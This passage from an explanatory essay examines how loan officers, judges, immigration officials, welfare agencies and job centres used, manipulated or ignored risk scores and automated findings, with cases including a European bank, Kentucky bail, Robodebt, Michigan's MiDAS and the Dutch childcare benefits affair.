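| 4:03 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The officer seems to have found that a small increase in income was not enough, tried a much lower figure for debts, and then tested whether a less extreme figure would also work. It did not, so the officer went back to €10,000. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier ones because one risk-management system stored every attempt, though officers generally did not know this.

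The researchers had data on 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010. A rule change helped them separate manipulation from ordinary corrections. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, applications first rated 12 passed, and officers entered them 1.9 times on average. Once a 12 meant rejection, the average rose to 2.8. For applicants rated 11 or better, who passed under both rules, the number of attempts barely changed.

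An officer might reasonably check a rejected application more carefully and find real mistakes. If so, the final rating should be just as reliable after five attempts as after one. Berg and colleagues compared loans that had the same final rating:

| Final rating | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the cut-off before January 2009 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
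| 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

There was almost no such difference two steps above the cut-off, where officers had little to gain. Defaults were also higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they reduced the debts or costs they had entered. Debts and costs were easier to falsify than income, because officers needed documents to support a higher income but could leave out a debt. The bank later checked a random sample of files, but did not check each loan before granting it.

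The cut-off still mattered despite the manipulation, since only about 16 per cent of applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last one. But in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They also found that officers with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year.

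The bank had intended to rely only on hard information, but a figure for debts, like the Colombian officer's count of restaurant tables, is only as reliable as the person who enters it. Officers found it harder to change the ratings of existing customers, because the bank calculated much of those ratings from account activity it recorded itself.

### What staff stood to gain

All the officers at this bank had the same bonus scheme, so Berg and colleagues could not show how they would have behaved on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a company that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. The officers made 31 per cent more loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger and the default rate rose by 28 per cent. This supports the view that pay drove much of the manipulation at the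 European bank, although the study did not involve a binding score.

Incentives also help explain the results in Colombia and Switzerland, even though neither experiment changed anyone's pay. In Colombia, committee members knew that their colleagues could soon compare their judgement with a score, and they put more effort into difficult cases. Swiss advisers gained nothing by following the tool and had some reason to fear its success, so they used their freedom to ignore it. The evidence here is less direct than in the lending studies, because the researchers inferred these motives from behaviour.

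Behncke and colleagues suggested paying advisers a bonus during a pilot if they followed the tool's recommendations, so that researchers could at least find out whether the recommendations worked. The European bank's experience suggests that advisers might manipulate the tool's inputs to earn the bonus. The Swiss database included a rating of each client's employability, which the advisers supplied. If the tool used that rating, an adviser could change it until the tool recommended the programme he or she had already chosen.

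## Risk scores in criminal courts and immigration detention, 2011–2019

American judges were as free as the Swiss job advisers to disregard a score, but their mistakes were more public. A judge may lose an election for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Researchers studied how such officials responded when a state or a federal agency gave them a score, added a recommendation to it or removed the recommendation.

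### What a bail judge decides

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the person from jail while the case goes on. The judge can release the person without payment or set money bail, a sum that somebody has to post before the person can leave. Judges are supposed to choose the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. People who cannot pay stay in jail, which can affect whether a court later convicts them.

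Kentucky's judges usually make this decision by telephone in a few minutes. A pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. Albright listened to eight sample calls from 2019, in which officers gave the defendant's name, age, charges and risk information and quoted from the police report. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

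The score predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be rearrested before the case ends. Like Burgess's parole table it is a checklist, though here the points count against the person and some facts weigh more than others. This is the version that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another case already pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
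| No verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| Missed court date in a criminal case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony | 1 |
| Missed court date for a traffic offence | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

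The judge hears only the risk level, which is low for up to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. A man with a pending case, a missed court date, an old misdemeanour and a drug history has 13 points, so his risk is moderate. If the officer cannot verify that he has a job or somebody who supports him, he has 14 points and his risk is high. The two points for an address could depend on who answered the phone, because the officer had to use the defendant's mobile to reach at least five people who could confirm it.

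Most scores in criminal courts are about this simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who went on to miss court or get rearrested and one who did neither, these tools rate the first as riskier between 64 and 73 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

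Reformers hoped that giving judges risk scores would be enough to shrink the jail population. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), reformers expected the scores to make decisions more uniform and to reserve incarceration for the people most likely to offend. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) encouraged them by suggesting that an algorithm could cut the jail population by 42 per cent without increasing crime. But the simulation let the algorithm make the decisions, which judges still made in almost every real court.

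### Kentucky's 2011 law

A Kentucky law that took effect on 8 June 2011 was meant to reverse the sharp growth in the state's prison and jail population between 2000 and 2010. During the telephone call, officers now had to tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which they could previously leave out. The state also began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

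Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first study of the results in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. Judges then returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

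Her study measured the effect of the whole law, which ran to about 150 pages. It could not show whether judges had responded to the prediction, which some were hearing for the first time, or to the recommendation.

### The effect of the recommendation alone

Albright's 2025 reanalysis separates the risk levels from the recommendation. Kentucky had calculated risk levels the same way since 18 March 2011, nearly three months before the law took effect in June, so for most judges only the recommendation was new.

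Albright first compared cases that received a recommendation with cases that did not. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so their cases show roughly what would have happened without one. Release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. Judges still required money or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended release without money bail.

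The other comparison covers cases near the boundary between 13 and 14 points. After the law, judges granted release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the boundary than just above it. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because people just above the boundary were also labelled "high risk" and more of them had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of people with 14 points who were granted such release.

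Some officers may not have mentioned the risk level before June 2011. If so, the law gave their judges a prediction as well as a recommendation, and its measured effect would combine the two. To find out how often judges had heard the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges reacted to the label equally whenever they heard it, they heard it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

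The 80 per cent figure is rough, since it depends on less than three months of cases before the law. Albright therefore also examined people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no points. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so hearing the label should have made little difference. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's estimate conflicts with this less than it seems to, because an increase of 30 to 40 per cent from a low base means about five more people released in every 100 near the boundary. Albright's data end in June 2013, shortly before Kentucky switched to another score, the Public Safety Assessment, so they cannot show whether the recommendation still had any effect by 2016.

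### Blame as an incentive

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame, and her model shows how this could sway a judge who already knows the risk. Judges in the model care only about how their mistakes look. A judge who releases a man without bail has made a visible mistake if he commits a crime. If she instead sets bail that he cannot pay, he stays in jail and nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime.

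An example with invented numbers shows how the state's recommendation can change the judge's decision. If she sets money bail, there is a 50 per cent chance that the man stays in jail, and she rates the harm to herself from being criticised for jailing him at 10. The expected harm from setting bail is therefore 5. If she releases him, there is a 20 per cent chance that he commits a new crime or misses a court date, which she rates at 30. The expected harm from release is 6, so she sets bail. If the state recommends release, she can partly blame the recommendation when something goes wrong, and the harm to her falls from 30 to 20. The expected harm from release drops to 4, so she releases him, although her view of the risk has not changed.

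Albright's results are strong evidence that recommendations did more than inform judges, because the Kentucky law changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. The results do not show that blame was the reason. Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. Another possible reason is that judges had to give an explanation, however short, to override a recommendation but not to follow it.

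The direct evidence for the role of blame is mostly anecdotal. After New York changed its bail law, judges there regularly announced in court that the law had forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites a more systematic finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. That arrest gives them no information about the next defendant, but it may remind them of the consequences of a mistake.

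An older study found a similar effect at sentencing. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. The errors contained no information about the offender, so judges were giving weight to the recommendation itself.

### Immigration detention

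Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, also has a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. After ICE changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release, release rates fell by 50 per cent, according to Albright's summary of Hausman (2024).

This is what one would expect if officials use recommendations to protect themselves from blame, since an officer who had been releasing people on the tool's advice would now have to do so on his or her own responsibility. But ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the 50 per cent is the joint effect of both changes. A woman whom the old tool would have rated low risk and recommended for release might be rated medium risk by the new one, with no recommendation. If the officer detains her, the reason may be the higher rating, the missing recommendation, or both. ICE's records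 don't allow the comparison Albright could make in Kentucky, between periods in which the calculation was identical and only the recommendation was new.

Another difference is that ICE officers work for the agency that removed the recommendation, whereas Kentucky's judges do not work for the legislature. Some officers may have understood the change as an instruction to detain more people.

### Sentencing in Virginia

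Virginia had introduced risk scores in sentencing a decade before Kentucky's law, mainly to save prison places. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To make room for them, it aimed to keep 25 per cent of non-violent offenders out of jail or prison, and a new Sentencing Commission designed a score to choose which ones. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

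A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet after the conviction, with facts such as the offender's age, sex, employment and criminal record. The points predict whether the person will be convicted of another felony within three years. The Commission set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring quarter of offenders would fall below it. For offenders below the threshold, the cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the sentence range that the state's guidelines suggest. The score is on a later page.

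Virginia's judges have to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. A low-risk tick only adds lighter sentences to the range the guidelines allow, so a judge could ignore it and send a low-risk thief to jail without giving a written reason.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the risk-score threshold were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score clearly had some influence, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

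Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after 2002. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. These shifts cancelled out, so the share of non-violent offenders who were incarcerated did not change. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

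Age explains part of this disappointing result. Young people reoffend more, so youth adds points in almost every risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame for a bad decision than a man of 40. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and compared this with what judges did:

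| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | What judges did | Full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges may have known that the young offenders were risky and decided that something else mattered more, so their leniency doesn't necessarily mean they were bad at predicting crime. Simulations like Kleinberg's can therefore count a merciful decision as a mistaken forecast. In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Later studies of bail tried to measure how often judges were right when they departed from a score.

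The score also predicted reoffending only weakly. Even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in it, though the model sorted many people into riskier and safer groups.

The findings on race are mixed. Black defendants had higher scores on average than white defendants, although race was not an input. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score had widened the racial gap in sentences across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase for black defendants. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a black defendant with the same score.

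Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders in 2001 to allow longer sentences for the most dangerous. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, while a low score didn't change the guidelines. People just above a threshold got sentences 34 per cent longer than people just below it. But among people convicted of rape, both the average sentence and the share who were locked up fell after the score was introduced.

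Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. If a lenient sentence went wrong, a judge could cite a worksheet with no boxes ticked as a second opinion. Judges may also have concluded from the scores that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, although the worksheet ranked people without giving the probability of a new offence. Sex offenders made up only 3 per cent of the cases, so the evidence is thinner than for the non-violent group, but it resembles what Albright found in Kentucky, except that in Virginia nobody had recommended leniency.

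### Before the score reaches the judge

Other people had influenced many of these decisions before a judge saw the file. About 88 per cent of Virginia's felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of those the prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a sentence that the judge only had to approve. The worksheet was available while they negotiated, and the prosecutor may have filled it in. Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that some of the leniency towards young defendants that seems to come from judges could therefore come from prosecutors.

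Judges sometimes had no score to follow. Only about 70 per cent of the Virginia offenders who appeared eligible had a score on file, though some of the others may not have been eligible. Before 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers could leave the risk level out of their call to the judge, and Albright estimates that judges went without it in about one case in five.

When judges did receive a score, its use depended heavily on the judge. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, examined Virginia, whose risk assessment instrument had a reputation as a national model. It found that judges there used risk assessment to very different degrees, and a survey showed them divided over whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

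Researchers who did fieldwork in courts came to a similar view. Christin (2017) compared criminal courts with online newsrooms, and Pruss (2023) studied judges' resistance to a score for predicting reoffending. Albright cites both for what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation officially adopts a tool but its staff keep working much as before. A court can then truthfully report that every file contains a score, even if hardly anyone uses it. The file also would not show that an officer had adjusted the entries behind the score, as one officer Riley interviewed did.

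## Automated debt and fraud findings in welfare, 2013–2023

Many American judges set risk scores aside, but in the same years some welfare agencies let software accuse people of debt or fraud. The agencies paid more people than their staff could check, and ministers expected computers to find overpayments cheaply by comparing databases. In Michigan and Australia, software issued findings that no caseworker had examined. In the Netherlands, a caseworker examined each file the software selected, but thousands of families still ended up with debts they could not pay.

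### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station.

A wrong payment is fraud only if the claimant misled the agency on purpose, and MiDAS could not observe intent. It spread the wages that employers reported each quarter evenly over the weeks, then compared them with the earnings that claimants reported each week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. When it found a mismatch, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to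 an online account that the person had stopped using. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded fraud. The agency could then demand the benefit back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

FOX 17 reported that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The following spring, state auditors concluded that the agency still needed to give people a clearer explanation of why it was accusing them.

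The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made on its own, and 93 per cent were wrong. That rate applies to findings by the computer system, not to every fraud case in Michigan (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then worked through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. The gap between the two rates does not show how much human checks helped, because the reviews covered different cases and the agency was reviewing its own decisions.

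Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Michigan Public (2016) reported that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Anyone who read the accounts could see the fifty-fold increase, though this does not prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money. Auditors had also criticised the agency at least five times since 2011, though not always over its fraud findings.

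Some of the system's mistakes favoured claimants. In a later audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the state's auditors found that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of cases, partly because it had not programmed MiDAS correctly. They estimated that the agency might have missed the chance to charge another $840 million.

### Half a year's work, averaged over a year

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the scheme later known as Robodebt to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), by the country's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied mainly on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for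 every fortnight.

An invented, simplified example shows the error. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the second half. He correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

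| Per fortnight | First half of the year, in work | Second half, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | No claim | A$500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | No claim | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |

The calculation gives him an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing. Another man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming, would have the same A$26,000 on his tax record and would owe the money. Because the yearly totals are the same, someone has to check payslips or bank statements to tell the two cases apart.

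Before Robodebt, an officer who noticed a mismatch in a claimant's reported income would often have asked the employer for pay records. The new scheme largely dropped this step and asked claimants to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could no longer get payslips from an employer they had left five years earlier, the scheme could calculate a debt from their averaged income. This moved the burden of proof from the government, where it normally lies, to claimants, who often needed documents that nobody had told them to keep.

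Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The next government counted more than 500,000 victims in its statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia), a figure that probably includes people who received a demand but paid nothing. Ministers had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to InQld (2023).

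### What the Robodebt inquiry found

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with its victims in 2020. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, examined how an unlawful scheme had lasted more than four years. It heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023.

Some officials had known of the legal problem from the beginning. In 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, and officials left its advice in draft. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

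The Commission also severely criticised ministers. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quoted some of its findings about the government his party had replaced. The Commission rejected as untrue Scott Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, disputed the findings against him. Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics that the Commission found he knew could not be right.

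Several bodies outside the department might have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of the appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the lawyers, and concluded that these checks either did not work or could not have worked. The government is unlikely to have continued the scheme out of ignorance, because public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016 and it kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

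### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest as a personal contribution. The Benefits department of the tax administration pays the allowance in advance. When it found a mistake, such as a partly unpaid contribution or a missing signature, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year, although the parents had already spent the money on childcare.

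Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €11,000. The parents should contribute €1,000 but pay only €600. If the allowance were reduced in proportion to the €11,600 the provider received, it would be €10,633 and the family would owe €367. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe the full €11,000. Because poorer parents received larger allowances, they generally faced the largest debts.

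No law required the Dutch Benefits department to reduce the whole allowance to zero. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, traces the rule to 2009, when the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do this. He replied that the department could set a lower allowance and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters, and later applied it to administrative errors too. Caseworkers had little room to soften it. In 2004 the government's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet wanted the department to operate like a machine and left it out.

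The courts made the rule harder to change. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the strict reading and for years declined to consider whether the debts were proportionate. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to collect only the unpaid contributions in one case. After the court upheld full recovery that December, his officials told him he no longer had a legal alternative, and he gave way. The court reversed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate recovery two months later. Bovens and Zouridis had warned that one mistaken reading of a law could affect every case once programmers built it into a system, but here lawyers, managers and judges spread the mistake.

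### Fraud teams and a savings target

In 2013 the Dutch press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected benefits through fake addresses. In response, the tax administration set up a team to pursue people who organised fraud. The team visited childcare organisations and passed its suspicions to the Benefits department, which could then stop the allowances of all of an organisation's customers. Parents had to send in many documents to prove they were entitled to the money, so the burden of proof moved to them, much as it did in Australia.

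In the best-known case, CAF 11, officials ordered a stop to the allowances of about 302 parents on 10 April 2014, but did not carry out their administrative check of the childminding agency until late May. Investigators and prosecutors then found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department continued to treat the parents as suspects.

Senior officials knew that this approach would hit innocent people. In a review of the team's work in February 2014, its managing director said that 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", figures he later testified were assumptions. The head of the tax administration accepted the approach anyway. Officials added telling politicians about the dilemma to their action list, but the inquiry committee could not find out whether anyone had done so.

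Parents who owed money could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The tax administration refused if it thought the debt came from malice or gross negligence, and demanded the full amount in 24 monthly instalments. For the invented family above, that would be about €458 a month. The administration applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check in 2020 found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by that year's standards. In some of these cases staff had failed to record a reason, so the figure does not mean that 94 per cent of the parents had behaved honestly. But in a 2016 memo, officials proposed applying the label without any check to everyone who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans.

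The department also had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 other ministries paid it €25 million a year for extra checks and expected it to earn the sum back by cutting incorrect payments. It hired about 100 staff on this basis. In late 2018 it moved people from handling objections to carrying out checks so that it could meet the target. As a result, a new director had to postpone 1,950 objections from parents by six weeks.

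### The model that chose files for review

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits department also used a risk model to choose which applications for rent and childcare allowances to review, according to a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Each month the model scored every new or changed application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and the number they reviewed depended on how many staff were free.

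*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the tax administration as saying that reviewers did not know an application's score or why it had been sent to them. Reviewers compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something looked wrong. Like the DWP's blind referrals in Britain, this kept the score from swaying reviewers. It also made it difficult for them to notice what the model was doing.

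Among other things, the model raised the score of applicants who were not Dutch, which the data protection authority judged unlawful and discriminatory. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so it did not use dual nationality, contrary to some accounts. Staff who investigated organised fraud, however, separately requested lists of applicants by nationality. In 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to choose whom to check, and it did not correct this until April 2019. According to Nextens, the authority's chairman said that the tax administration had misled his investigators several times.

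Even without the question about nationality, the highest childcare scores would have gone disproportionately to vulnerable people. Applicants with a family income below €20,000, those without a partner and those with several children in childcare were all over-represented. The model had learned partly from applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and the files it selected became new training examples. If staff judged a poor family's application incorrect because paperwork was missing, the model could learn to select more families like that one. The department added some randomly chosen files, which would have limited this effect, but it did not properly review whom the model was selecting until late 2019.

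The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The model was not necessarily right that often, because officials applied the law very strictly, and an applicant could lose the allowance over an unanswered letter or a reply that the department failed to record properly.

The department later compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that it had selected in other ways. Two professors checked the design and results of this study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The comparison group for rent turned out to be unsuitable, but the childcare figures are informative:

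| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant did not reply in full | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the person for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The law required staff to send a reminder before stopping an allowance, but managers had decided in 2013 not to send reminders. In 100 sampled cases where the model had selected the file and staff stopped the childcare allowance, 88 applicants had not replied in full, and staff had sent a reminder to six. Few people in the model's childcare group filed an objection or asked for a review, but of the 67 who did, 46 won at least something.

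The department reported no sign that people were treated more harshly after the model selected them. But for each outcome, such as a stopped or reduced allowance, the researchers had deliberately drawn equal numbers of files from both groups, so their sample cannot show whether people selected by the model lost their allowance more often. They also did not ask whether any individual decision was correct.

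### Did the algorithm do it?

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021, and DutchNews.nl (2021) described people who had lost jobs, marriages and homes over the smallest mistakes on a form. Many people now describe that affair and Robodebt as cases of an algorithm accusing the innocent. The description fits Michigan best, because the MiDAS software made the fraud findings itself, but even there people had decided that an unanswered questionnaire would count as proof of intent and that nobody needed to look at the case afterwards.

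Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not a predictive algorithm. The software correctly divided annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debt. Automation made it possible to produce hundreds of thousands of these debts because each one no longer took up an officer's time. Officials chose to treat the average as evidence of what people had earned each fortnight, and they and their ministers kept the scheme going despite the warnings.

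In the Dutch case, the worst treatment was a label of malice or gross negligence, which the tax administration applied to at least 25,000 people. It applied the label 3,697 times after the model had selected a file, so no more than about 15 per cent of the labels can have followed selection by the model. The estimate is rough, because the smaller figure is a count of labels and the larger a count of people, and the periods differ slightly, but most people who received the label must have come to the administration's attention in some other way.

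In the same data, much depended on what happened after the model selected an application. About 12 per cent of the selected childcare applications led to the label, compared with 1 per cent of the selected rent applications. Staff handled the two kinds of file in much the same way, but childcare debts were larger. In some periods, a debt above a certain amount led to the label automatically, regardless of the risk score.

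The model itself caused harm. It directed more checks at foreigners and poor families, and new applicants could wait months for money while staff reviewed their applications. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry into how the affair could have happened, found that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also blamed stricter fraud laws and cuts to public services that had left people with less help filling in forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

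If the department had stopped using the model in 2014 and changed nothing else, the fraud teams would still have stopped the allowances of the CAF 11 parents, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have turned small errors into large debts. If it had kept the model but followed the State Advocate's advice, foreign parents would still have faced discriminatory checks, but a parent who was €400 short would have had to repay €367 rather than €11,000.

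## Job centres and police forces that followed the score or set it aside, 2014–2022

Swiss job advisers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for their clients. Poland gave its job centres a tool with a similar purpose in 2014, and according to early figures, staff changed its result in fewer than one case in 100. Nobody had shown that either tool's advice was good, so its quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

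### Twenty-four questions

Poland had more than 2 million registered unemployed people in 2012. In 2011, fewer than 13 in 100 got a place on an employment programme, such as training or a subsidised job. The law gave priority to groups such as young people and the long-term unemployed, but about 90 per cent of jobseekers qualified, so caseworkers had to choose among them. The labour ministry wanted more control over these choices. It could not simply give orders, because job centres belonged to local government, but it supplied their software.

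The ministry's profiling software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the person's registration record, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A caseworker asked the other 16 questions in an interview and picked the replies from fixed lists that the jobseeker could not see. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse job prospects. The total determined what help a person could get (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, 2020). The shares below come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

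| Profile | Points | Share of jobseekers | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | 2% | Mainly job vacancies, with training or a business grant if the job centre thought it justified |
| II | 23 to 59 | 65% | The full range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and business grants |
| III | 60 to 155 | 33% | No regular programmes, only special schemes and outsourced services that few areas offered |

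The one advantage of profile III was that people in it did not have to look for work to keep the free health insurance that came with registering as unemployed.

Many of the points concerned attitude. In this invented example, a woman's remaining answers all score zero:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Female | 1 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for two years or more | 6 |
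| Lives in a village far from jobs | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| Would not have registered if already insured | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
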